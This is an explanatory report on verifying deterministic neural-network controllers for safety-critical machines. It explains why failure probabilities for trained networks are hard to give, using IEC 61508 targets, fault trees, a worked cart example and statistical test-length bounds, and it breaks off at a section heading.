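# Verifying deterministic neural-network controllers when a failure probability cannot readily be given

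## Neural-network controllers and the usual ways of assessing safety

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature and switches a heater on or off. Many industrial controllers follow rules written by an engineer, or use a physical model of the machine to calculate the best command at each moment (model predictive control). A neural-network controller uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that training sets. The network can learn from recorded or simulated data where no good physical model exists, and can also learn to imitate an existing model predictive controller. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues list several projects at the particle-physics laboratory, including a network that regulates a cooling tower and another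 that steers a particle beam.

Someone has to show that a neural-network controller is safe before it runs a machine that can hurt people. The usual approach, probabilistic assessment, combines the failure probabilities of a system's components into a probability of harm. Engineers often cannot assign a credible failure probability to a trained network, because it fails through flaws in what it learned and not through wear. They have therefore turned to other evidence, including mathematical proof and directed searches for failures.

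### The controller, the plant and the loop between them

The physical system under control is the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a vehicle or a cooling tower. Its condition at time t is its state, x(t), which may be a single number such as a temperature or a long list of positions, speeds and pressures. The controller reads the state and issues a command, u(t). Two equations describe the whole arrangement:

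x(t+1) = g(x(t), u(t))

u(t) = f(x(t))

Here g describes the plant's behaviour and f is the controller. They form a closed loop, in which each command changes the next measurement and so the next command. A small error in one command can therefore grow or die away over time, depending on the plant. Real loops also have sensors that measure only part of the state and a target value that an operator sets. In the two equations, the controller measures the whole state exactly and no target value appears.

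In a neural-network controller, f is a chain of layers. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, writes each layer as a weighted sum followed by an activation function. The layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W and adds a list of offsets b, which gives z = Wx + b. It then applies the activation function to every entry of z and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer has no activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Since a ReLU has two straight pieces, a network that uses ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each region.

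The designer chooses the number of layers and units. Training then adjusts the weights and offsets until the network does well on its training data or in simulation. Engineers usually freeze these numbers before installing the network. The installed network performs only multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, none of which involves chance. It is deterministic in the sense that the same input always gives the same output, apart from rounding differences if someone moves the network to another processor. A deterministic controller can still be wrong, and it will repeat the error whenever the same input returns. Gusts of wind and sensor noise can also still affect the plant around it.

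Some controllers do not fit this description. A few keep learning during operation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, warns that this undermines earlier verification, because the behaviour drifts away from what the tests covered. Other controllers draw each action at random from a distribution that the network computes. Both kinds raise separate problems and are outside the scope of this report. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, can be deterministic, but they are considerably harder to verify. Most of the methods below deal with feedforward networks, which have no such memory.

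### A loop small enough to check by hand

Let the state be one number x, which starts somewhere in the interval [-1, 1]. The network has two ReLUs and computes

u = -0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(-x)

and the plant adds the command to the state:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The system is unsafe when |x| exceeds 2. For example, x could be a cart's distance from the middle of a short track, with a drop beyond 2 on either side.

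Suppose the cart starts at x = 0.8. The first ReLU outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 0, so the command is -0.4 and the cart moves to 0.4. From x = -1, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. The command is then +0.5 and the cart moves to -0.5. These two cases cover everything the network can do. For x ≥ 0 only the first term is active and u = -0.5x. For x < 0 only the second is active, and 0.5 times -x is again -0.5x. The closed loop therefore reduces to

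x(t+1) = x(t) - 0.5x(t) = 0.5x(t)

and the state halves at every step. After t steps its size is |x(0)| divided by 2 to the power t, which never exceeds 1. The loop is safe from every starting point in [-1, 1], at all times.

That argument is a complete proof of safety, and it contains no probabilities. It works because the network's two linear pieces happen to join into one straight line. A useful controller has far too many pieces to check by hand.

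### Hazards and target probabilities

The usual safety assessment starts with the whole machine and considers its components later. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that may lead to harm. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a washing machine. The hazards are the water and the rotating drum, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the drum turns. To find such events in an industrial plant, specialists in its design, operation and maintenance hold structured workshops, the best known of which is the hazard and operability study. For each event, they ask what could go wrong, how often it happens and what the consequences are.

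If the risk is higher than the operator or the law accepts, something must reduce it. Often this is a safety function, such as a circuit that shuts a valve when the pressure climbs too high. The standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998 and now in its 2010 edition, is the general framework for electronic and programmable safety functions, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, and attaches a range of target failure probabilities to each level:

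| Level | Probability of failing when needed (needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen gives the example of a safety function with a failure probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. If the plant needs the function once a year, the function will fail when needed about once in 200 years, so it cuts the frequency of the hazardous event by a factor of 200. The hourly figures in the right-hand column matter more for a controller, because it acts all the time. Ordinary control usually lies outside the standard's scope, and separate safety functions protect against its failures. But the hourly figures apply where safety depends on the control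 itself, as in much machinery and in railway signalling. They are demanding, since 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour is about one in 11,000 years of continuous running.

### Fault trees and failure rates

Engineers often draw a fault tree to find out whether a design meets its target. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 for the Minuteman missile. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early estimate of the chance of bringing Apollo astronauts home safely was unacceptably low, and that this discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

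A fault tree starts from one undesired outcome, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. The basic events at the bottom of the tree are those the analyst does not break down further. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, draws the tree for a fire-water system in which one engine drives two pumps and a pressure controller opens a valve. The system fails if the valve, the engine, the pressure sensor or the pressure controller fails, if a shared cause disables both pumps, or if the two pumps fail separately. Each of these is a minimal cut set, a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event.

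For independent events A and B, an AND gate has probability P(A)P(B), and an OR gate has probability P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B). When the probabilities are small, analysts multiply them within each minimal cut set and add the products. Suppose each of the five single causes in the fire-water system has a probability of 0.001, and each pump has a separate failure probability of 0.01. The pumps together contribute 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the total is 5 × 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0051. Better pumps would hardly change this total, but a better engine or valve would. Much of the method's value lies in findings like this, which can hold even when the individual numbers are rough.

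Still, the calculation cannot start until somebody supplies a probability for every basic event, as Stamatelatos and colleagues state. For hardware the probability usually comes from a failure rate, written λ, which engineers estimate from test results, handbooks and maintenance records. If the rate is constant, the probability that a device has failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 - exp(-λt)

With λ = 0.0001 per hour, a device has about a 4.9% chance of failing within 500 hours. Over the same period, a system that needs two such devices to work has a 9.5% chance of failing, and a system that needs only one of the two has a 0.24% chance. The last figure assumes that the devices fail independently. Two shutdown valves with the same undersized actuator do not fail independently, so the fire-water tree has a separate entry for a shared cause.

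A constant rate also means that a device that has lasted 1,000 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This describes many components fairly well in mid-life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in.

### Random and systematic failures

Failure rates suit random failures much better than systematic ones. A random failure comes from wear or chance, usually in hardware, as when a contact corrodes or a part cracks from fatigue. Nobody can say when a given part will break, but a large population of similar parts breaks at a fairly steady rate, and that rate can go into a fault tree. A systematic failure comes from a fault that was in the design, the installation or the procedures from the start. It recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur, and it stops only when someone removes the fault. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector that may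 never detect smoke because it is in the wrong place, even though every part of it works.

Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic, and Lundteigen and Rausand classify them that way in *Failures and Failure Classification*. IEC 61508 treats systematic failures differently from random hardware failures. The target probabilities in the table above are measures for random hardware failures, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*. For systematic failures, the standard relies on rules for how people work: documentation of each development step, modular design, reviews and tests, with stricter demands at higher levels. One of its lists of techniques for avoiding design faults includes formal methods, meaning mathematical specification and analysis, as a recommended option from SIL 2 upwards.

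In practice, failure statistics also include some systematic faults, because maintenance crews do not always find the underlying cause of a failure and the same fault returns at irregular intervals. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to contribute more than random ones to the failure rates that operators observe. A failure rate can therefore include some systematic failures after they have occurred, given many similar devices and a long record of use.

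A neural-network controller can have both random and systematic failures. The processor that runs it may break at random, and a failure rate describes that well enough. If the processor works perfectly but the learned function gives a dangerous command, the failure is systematic. A fault tree for the cart would have "|x| exceeds 2" as its top event, and beneath it an OR gate for a broken sensor, a jammed motor, a failed processor and a wrong command from the network. The first three have failure rates. The fourth doesn't need one because the algebra rules it out. For a network too large for such algebra, the fourth entry stays blank until someone finds another way to fill it.

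### What a proof has to state

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the controller or the closed loop must or must not do. "The temperature must never go above 60°C" is close to one, but it omits the plant's initial state, how long the requirement applies and which disturbances it covers. Fink and colleagues describe a process for settling such questions in which a safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete and a specialist in formal methods translates it into logic. They often have to repeat these steps several times because each profession has its own vocabulary.

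The simplest specifications concern only the network and have the form "if x is in the set X, then f(x) is in the set Y". For the cart, one could require that every x in [-1, 1] gives a command in [-0.5, 0.5], and the network meets this requirement. One can also use this form to determine whether a controller can do something it should. In the CERN cooling-tower study, engineers wanted to know whether the network could ever command fan speeds in a certain range. They posed the claim that no input leads to a speed in that range, so any counterexample would be an input that does.

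A specification of the closed loop covers whole sequences of states. For the cart, it requires that |x(t)| ≤ 2 at every time t, from every x(0) in [-1, 1]. The requirement on the network's output does not guarantee this by itself. A controller that always commanded +0.5 would also keep its output in [-0.5, 0.5], but it would take the cart from x = 1 to 1.5, then 2, then over the edge to 2.5.

Formal verification means proving that a model of the system meets its specification for every input in the stated set. A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe. Declaring the cart safe because it passed a thousand simulations is not sound, since a dangerous starting point may lie between the ones tested. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the model is safe. The two properties are separate. For example, a program that always answers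 "unsure" is sound but incomplete, and it is useless in practice. Both properties concern only the model. If the real cart has a loose wheel that the plant equation omits, a sound method can still prove the model safe.

Many methods are sound but incomplete because they use an over-approximation, a computed set that contains every possible outcome and usually some impossible ones. After one step the cart's true position lies in [-0.5, 0.5]. A method that returned [-0.8, 0.8] would include positions the cart cannot reach, but all of them are safe, so it would still prove the step safe. A method that returned [-2.4, 2.4] would also be correct, but it would not prove the step safe, because the result does not show whether the cart can reach the positions beyond 2. Tighter sets usually take longer to compute, a trade-off that Everett regards as inherent in this kind of analysis.

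## Why a deterministic controller has no ready-made failure probability

The cart's fault tree had no probability for a wrong command from the network. That probability is hard to find even though the network is deterministic and anyone with a copy can compute its output for any input. Yet engineers and regulators often call such networks unpredictable.

### Fixed outputs that look like chance

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, states in subclause 8.4.1 that AI models are often deterministic, although their outputs "seem to be probabilistic". Subclause 9.2.4 repeats the point for testing. The outputs seem probabilistic largely because of the environment. When a machine can meet a vast number of situations, and new ones keep appearing, good behaviour in the situations engineers have examined does not guarantee good behaviour in the rest.

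Suppose a controller has six inputs, each between -1 and 1 and rounded to three decimal places. It has about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ possible input combinations, and a computer evaluating a billion per second would need about 2,000 years to check them all. The weights determine the output for every combination, but nobody has looked at more than a tiny fraction of these outputs. An engineer trying to predict whether the network will fail tomorrow does not know which combinations will arrive or which ones produce bad outputs. The errors have no visible pattern, so they look much like chance.

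Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, reasons that each response of a frozen model is permanently right or wrong, so every wrong one is a systematic failure. The safety consultancy Adelard, in its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for Britain's nuclear regulator, agrees that the failures of such components are systematic in principle. But Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as random, because nobody can work out precisely which inputs cause them.

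Chance can affect a network earlier, during training. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) cites work by Ross Anderson's group, which found networks whose decisions depended on the order of their training data. Two networks trained on the same examples can therefore have different faults. These faults do not change once the weights are frozen.

### One network, three failure probabilities

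The cart from the previous section can show where a failure probability comes from. Its network had two ReLUs, and it halved the cart's distance from the middle at every step. Now suppose training left three more ReLUs in the network, so that the command is

u = -0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(-x) + 1000 ReLU(x - 0.702) - 2000 ReLU(x - 0.705) + 1000 ReLU(x - 0.708)

Below x = 0.702 the three new ReLUs all output zero, and the network behaves as before. Between 0.702 and 0.705 only the first is active, and it adds 1000(x - 0.702) to the command, an amount that climbs from 0 to 3. At 0.705 the second switches on with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so the added amount falls as steeply as it rose and returns to zero at 0.708. Above 0.708 all three are active and their contributions cancel exactly, since -702 + 1410 - 708 = 0. Together they produce a spike in the command, 3 units high and 0.006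 wide. Weights this large exaggerate the fault, but they keep the arithmetic short.

The cart is unsafe when |x| exceeds 2. On the rising side of the spike, the next state is 0.5x + 1000(x - 0.702), which exceeds 2 when x is above 704/1000.5, or about 0.7036. On the falling side, it is 0.5x + 1000(0.708 - x), which exceeds 2 when x is below 706/999.5, or about 0.7064. The cart therefore becomes unsafe in one step from any start between those two values. For example, it moves from 0.705 to 3.3525. From 0.70 and 0.71, it moves to 0.35 and 0.355, as intended.

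How likely is a failure? Pai defines the failure probability of a trained model as

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of w(x) P(x)

where w(x) is 1 if the response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs. For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum. The unsafe interval is about 0.0027 wide, so if all starts within some range are equally likely, the answer is the share of that range that the unsafe interval takes up:

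| Range of starting positions | Probability that the next state is unsafe |
|---|---|
| [-1, 1] | 0.0027 / 2 ≈ 0.00135 |
| [-0.5, 0.5] | 0 |
| [0.70, 0.71] | 0.0027 / 0.01 ≈ 0.27 |

A few starts just outside the unsafe interval lead to a failure one or two steps later, but they add less than 1% to these figures.

The network is the same in all three rows. Under the targets for safety functions that work on demand, the first result would be in the SIL 2 range, the second would satisfy every level and the third would satisfy none. This comparison is only an illustration, because those targets are for random hardware failures. In Pai's formula, the network's weights determine w(x), while P(x) is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations that a system meets in use. P(x) depends on where people put the cart, so it can't be found by inspecting the network.

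### The missing operational profile

IEC 61508 gives a similar reason for not assigning failure rates to systematic failures. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the standard's definitions, under which systematic failures "by their very nature, cannot be accurately predicted" because the events leading to them are hard to predict. For the cart, those events are starts near 0.705. Ladkin adds that "random" in the standard refers only to equipment breaking, which differs from its meaning in probability theory.

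A failure can be systematic and still have a probability. The cart's failure is entirely systematic, yet it has an exact probability once somebody supplies the profile. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions, since a valve wears faster in a hot and dirty plant. But thousands of similar valves work under broadly similar conditions, so a handbook can list a usable rate for them. A handbook entry for the cart's network would have to range from 0 to 0.27 or higher, depending on the user.

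Ordinary software has the same problem, and engineers were arguing about it long before anyone proposed neural networks for such work. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) describes the dispute. Some specialists held that software never fails, because nothing in it physically changes when it produces a wrong result. Others held that a program either works or does not, so its reliability is one or zero. A common reply was that the randomness comes from the inputs. Finelli used the term "error crystals" for regions of the input space in which a program gives wrong results. A failure occurs when the sequence of inputs enters one of these regions. The interval from 0.7036 to 0.7064 is an error crystal.

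Practice was just as divided. According to the National Research Council, General Electric left software failures out of the risk assessment for one reactor design, assuming that quality assurance had dealt with them. For another design, Westinghouse used a figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand for any software module. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in 1995 that quantitative methods for digital systems were not developed enough to be standard practice. Pai explains that aviation guidelines deliberately assign no failure probability to software and instead require more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) extends the usual reasoning to components built from data, which also fail systematically and also have no probabilistic targets in the standards.

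Neural networks make the profile harder to use. If a conventional program shuts a valve above 60°C, an engineer can read the threshold in the code and needs to know only how often the temperature passes it, so a rough profile is enough. For the faulty cart, a record of starting positions in steps of 0.1 would be useless, because the starts counted between 0.7 and 0.8 could all be inside the error crystal or all outside it. The profile has to be as fine as the faults, and nobody knows in advance how fine that is or where to look. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) puts probabilistic assessment first among its main challenges, and its open questions include how to connect probabilities measured on a data set with those in the real environment.

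In a closed loop, the profile also depends partly on the controller. The fault-free cart spends most of its time near the middle because its network keeps steering it there. A different network would take the cart through different states, so a profile recorded with the old network might not fit the new one.

### The nuclear regulators' statement

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that currently "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They added that this makes it difficult to trust such a component with any level of integrity. The surrounding architecture may have to provide that integrity instead, for example through conventional equipment that limits what the component can command. According to its disclaimer,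 the document is neither a requirement nor guidance.

Taken literally, the statement is too strong. Pai's formula gives an exact failure probability for the cart once the profile is known, and researchers have proposed ways to estimate the probability for larger networks from tests and operating records. The statement is easier to defend as a claim that no method is generally accepted for networks complex enough to be useful. The American regulator's own staff said something close to this about ordinary digital systems in 1995.

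The regulators observe that many AI systems keep adapting in service, so earlier test results soon lose their value. This reason does not apply to frozen controllers, but two others do. It is not yet feasible to interpret how an AI system gets from its inputs to its outputs, and most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance.

Conventional aircraft software has no failure probability either. Regulators can accept it because they have other evidence: written requirements, reviews of the design against those requirements, and tests based on the program's structure. Much of this evidence is unavailable for a neural network, so the lack of a failure probability matters more.

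### No specification to break down

In conventional development, engineers break a system requirement into smaller and smaller component requirements, until each corresponds to a piece of the design that somebody can review and test. A network's behaviour comes from its training data and the error measure that training minimises. According to TR 5469 (subclause 9.2.1), these replace the specification, and nobody can trace a given aspect of the behaviour to an individual statement. Adelard calls the training data the specification, and observes that if engineers had a rule giving the right output for every input, they could probably write the program without AI.

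This argument is strongest for tasks such as finding people in images, where nobody can define the right answer exactly. It is weaker for neural-network controllers, many of which have a clear top-level specification. The cart's requirement, for example, is that |x| must never exceed 2. A network that imitates a model predictive controller even has a reference answer for every input, because engineers can run the original controller and compare the outputs.

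They lack everything below it. No requirement for the cart mentions 0.702 or describes what the third ReLU should do, so a reviewer who noticed the weight of 1000 would have nothing to compare it with. In a conventional program, a line that added 3 to the command near x = 0.705 would need a reason, and a reviewer could ask for it. Training data do not replace the missing requirements. In the words of TR 5469, "What is not in the data cannot be learned", and even what is in the data may be learned imperfectly. If the training set contained no starts between 0.702 and 0.708, nothing in training would have discouraged the spike.

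Conventional software can have bad specifications too, and IEC 61508 lists human error in the safety requirements among the causes of systematic failure. But reviewers can examine and extend an incomplete list of requirements. Only learned components have no requirements below the level of the whole component. Ladkin (2024) makes a related point, arguing that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose internal structure resists analysis.

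### What a passed test says about nearby inputs

No one can test every input of a conventional program either, so testers concentrate on boundaries. For a program that shuts a valve above 60°C, they might try 59.9, 60 and 60.1 degrees, and perhaps one value far from the threshold on each side. These few tests can stand for all temperatures because the code shows that the program's behavior changes only at the threshold.

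According to Adelard, this practice assumes that testers can find the boundaries and that the program behaves predictably between them. Both assumptions may fail for a trained network, and Adelard notes that AI algorithms have shown defects far from any expected edge case. TR 5469 attributes the difficulty to the structure of most data-driven components, which does not resemble the structure of the problem. In conventional software the two structures resemble each other to some extent, and testers use one to explore the other.

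The faulty cart passes tests that look thorough. If an engineer tested every position from -1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the network would pass all 201 tests, because the fault lies between the tests at 0.70 and 0.71. Random testing does somewhat better, but 1,000 starts drawn uniformly from [-1, 1] would still miss the fault with probability 0.99865 to the power 1,000, or about 26%.

A passed test can show that nearby starts are safe too, because a ReLU network is continuous and its slope is bounded. For the cart, moving the start by some distance changes the next state by at most 1000.5 times that distance. If a test's next state is within 0.5 of the middle, it is at least 1.5 from being unsafe, so the first step is also safe from any start within 1.5/1000.5, or about 0.0015, of the tested one. About 670 evenly spaced tests with that result would prove the first step safe from every start in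 [-1, 1]. For a controller with six inputs and the same spacing, the number of tests rises to 670⁶, or about 9 × 10¹⁶.

Conventional software can be worse in this respect. A mistyped condition or a number too large for its memory cell can produce a wrong result at one isolated input, with no slope leading up to it. But such a fault is in a line of code that a reviewer might read. The equivalent for a network is to check where each ReLU switches on. For the cart these points are 0, 0.702, 0.705 and 0.708, and a tester who tried all four would find the fault at once. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Most never occur, but the rest are usually still far too many to check by hand.

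Steep changes also occur in real networks. TR 5469 describes adversarial attacks, in which an attacker uses optimisation to find a tiny change to the input that greatly changes the output. Such changes rarely arise by accident, but TR 5469 warns that ordinary sensor noise or a hardware fault may also shift the output by more than a negligible amount.

### Behaviours that nobody can check one by one

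Safety engineers usually assign each identified risk its own countermeasures and try to keep these from interfering with one another. For example, a pressure limit and a speed limit may be separate pieces of code, so an engineer can verify the pressure limit and leave it unchanged while a colleague revises the speed limit.

Training does not keep countermeasures separate in this way. TR 5469 (subclause 9.2.2) explains that developers can add examples meant to reduce a particular risk, but cannot be certain how those examples affect the trained model or test their effect separately. Examples added later for a second risk may also undo what the network learned about the first. According to Adelard, changing an AI component to correct one error affects its behaviour across all inputs and is likely to introduce other errors. After each change, developers have to repeat all the tests and often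 the whole training process.

The cart's fault is unusually easy to repair because it occupies three ReLUs that do nothing else, and deleting them restores the safe controller. In a trained network, the same units usually contribute to both good and bad commands, so there is no faulty part to remove. Repairs to conventional software can also have side effects, which is why programmers rerun old tests after a change, but these are much easier to contain because programmers can often confine a change to one module and argue that the others are unaffected.

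In a hardware fault tree, an analyst who has no failure rate for a pump can break "pump fails" down into the failure of a seal, a bearing or a motor, and look up those rates. "Wrong command from the network" can't be broken down this way, because a single ReLU isn't right or wrong by itself and so has no useful failure rate.

### Conditions that drift

Even a credible failure probability, calculated from a measured operational profile, may not stay valid for long. TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, the inputs move away from those in the training data, for example because the season changes or a technician fits a sensor with a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the right response to an input changes. For example, a machine that now runs faster needs a larger safety distance, even though the distance sensor gives the same readings as before.

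Both problems can affect the cart. If operators always start it at exactly 0.70, the faulty network behaves well and the failure probability is zero. Suppose a new sensor then reads 0.005 too high. The network receives 0.705 and issues a command of 2.6475, and the cart lands at 3.3475. The failure probability is now 1, although the network has not changed.

An example of concept drift is replacing the motor with a stronger one, so that each command from the original, fault-free network moves the cart five times as far. The closed loop becomes x(t+1) = x(t) - 2.5x(t) = -1.5x(t). A cart that starts at 1 goes to -1.5 and then to 2.25, which is over the edge. Even the mathematical proof from the previous section no longer applies, because it was about a different plant.

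Any controller with fixed rules can fail in these ways, even a thermostat with a few lines of code. Designers of a conventional controller can at least write down what they assumed about the sensor and the motor, and maintenance staff can check those assumptions when they replace a part. The assumptions behind a neural network are implicit in its training data, and TR 5469 links data drift to training sets that omitted some conditions the machine would later encounter.

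The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the network on newer data. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that retraining has its own risks, such as overfitting the new data or introducing new biases. Drift has already changed P(x) in Pai's formula, and retraining changes w(x) as well. The new network's error crystals may be anywhere, so a failure probability measured on the old network is weak evidence about the new one.

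## Failure probabilities estimated from tests, models and operating records

Drift and an unknown operational profile make a failure probability hard to estimate, but it is still meaningful. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that wherever engineers quantify risk, it is unreasonable to exempt the software. An analyst who leaves "wrong command from the network" out of a fault tree in effect gives it a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate.

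### Chance enters through the inputs

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, turn the idea that a program's randomness comes from its inputs into a formula. Suppose every input has the same probability p of triggering a fault, and the program receives K inputs per hour. The probability of at least one failure within t hours is

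P(t) = 1 - (1 - p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 - exp(-Kpt)

This is the formula for a hardware part with a constant failure rate, with Kp in place of λ. A permanent flaw in a program can therefore produce the same failure statistics as a corroding contact, and its failure probability can go into the same fault tree.

The formula assumes that the inputs are independent, but inside a closed loop they rarely are. If the fault-free cart is at 0.4 now, it will be at 0.2 one step later. For a controller it makes more sense to count whole runs, such as one start of the cart, one landing or one encounter between two aircraft, and to let p be the failure probability per run. Controller runs are also easier to judge than those of much other software, because the closed-loop specification gives a clear test for failure, such as whether the cart went beyond 2.

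### The number of failure-free tests

Suppose testers draw n runs independently from the operational profile and see no failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 - p)^n. The testers want this chance to be no more than some small number a, so that a controller with a failure probability of p or worse would be unlikely to pass. Setting (1 - p)^n = a and taking logarithms gives

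n = ln(a) / ln(1 - p)

With a = 0.01, a record without failures gives 99% confidence that the failure probability is below p. For p = 0.0001, the formula gives about 46,000 tests. For small p, the number of tests is close to 4.6/p, so a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. The same calculation works for failures per hour, with hours of operation in place of tests. The table applies it to the upper limit of each safety integrity level, although those limits in IEC 61508 were intended for random hardware failures.

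| Level | Failure-free tests for a function that works on demand | Failure-free hours for continuous control |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 44 | 460,000 (53 years) |
| SIL 2 | 459 | 4.6 million (530 years) |
| SIL 3 | 4,603 | 46 million (5,300 years) |
| SIL 4 | 46,050 | 460 million (53,000 years) |

An ordinary project could run the tests in the middle column. The faulty cart's network commands a violent push from starts near 0.705. With starts spread evenly over [-1, 1], its failure probability is about 0.00135, so it should not pass a test that requires a probability below 0.001. It has about a 0.2% chance of getting through 4,603 random starts without a failure, so testers would almost certainly catch the fault, even if they knew nothing about ReLUs or where to look.

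If one run fails, the testers can still support the same claim with more runs, about 66,000 in total for p = 0.0001. If they retrain the network after the failure, they have to restart the count from zero, because the retrained network may have different faults.

The 99% confidence figure means that a controller with a failure probability of at least 0.0001 would have passed no more than 1% of the time. It doesn't mean that the failure probability has a 99% chance of being below 0.0001. The figure holds only for the profile from which the testers drew the runs.

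### One failure in a billion hours

The right-hand column of the table concerns a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, although Littlewood and Strigini note that this figure formally excludes software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Supporting the one-in-a-billion figure with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or some 526,000 years.

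Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion from a slightly different requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for one failure is still 114 years. They observe that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

Finding faults, repairing them and extrapolating the improvement can also take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged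 from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that occur often tend to be found first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. They also note that repairs can introduce new faults, which most of these extrapolations ignore.

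According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Computing has changed part of this argument since 1993. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors can simulate 4.6 billion hours in about 19 days. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with only one input a month could meet their requirement after about 16 days of fast testing, but they thought real-time systems received inputs too often and were too slow to test for this to help. A small network in a simple simulator can be fast enough, but the tests cannot show that the simulator is right to one part in a billion. For example, if the simulated cart never has a loose wheel, no number of simulated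 hours can provide evidence about failures caused by loose wheels.

### Starting from prior evidence

The test-length formula does not account for anything engineers knew before the first test. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can include that knowledge in a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and update the distribution as results come in.

A prior that contains almost no information doesn't help much. If every value of the failure probability p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, then after n failure-free runs the probability that the next run fails is 1/(n + 2). The probability that another n runs all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over half when n is large. So if the only evidence of a machine's reliability is a million failure-free runs, it has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next million.

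A stronger prior changes the picture. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the controller has no dangerous fault at all, and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. For any particular value of p in the remaining 10%, the probability that the next run fails, after n good ones, is

0.1 p(1 - p)^n / (0.9 + 0.1(1 - p)^n)

If p were large, the tests would almost certainly have produced a failure, and a very small p would do little harm, so the worst value lies in between, close to 1/n. That value gives a result of about 0.039/n. After 46,000 good runs, this is 8.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 25 times lower than with the uninformative prior. Reaching one in a billion takes about 39 million good runs. If each run lasts an hour, 1,000 machines could complete them in four and a half years of continuous use.

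This is probably the best reply to the impossibility results, but it depends on the 90% belief. With 50%, the result is about seven times worse. For conventional software, an assessor can base such a belief on reviews and on the record of similar programs by the same team. Neither is strong evidence for a trained network, whose weights nobody can review. A mathematical proof covering all inputs would be much better evidence. The remaining doubt would mostly concern the model of the plant, the sensors and the tools that produced the proof.

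### How nuclear analysts fill in the number

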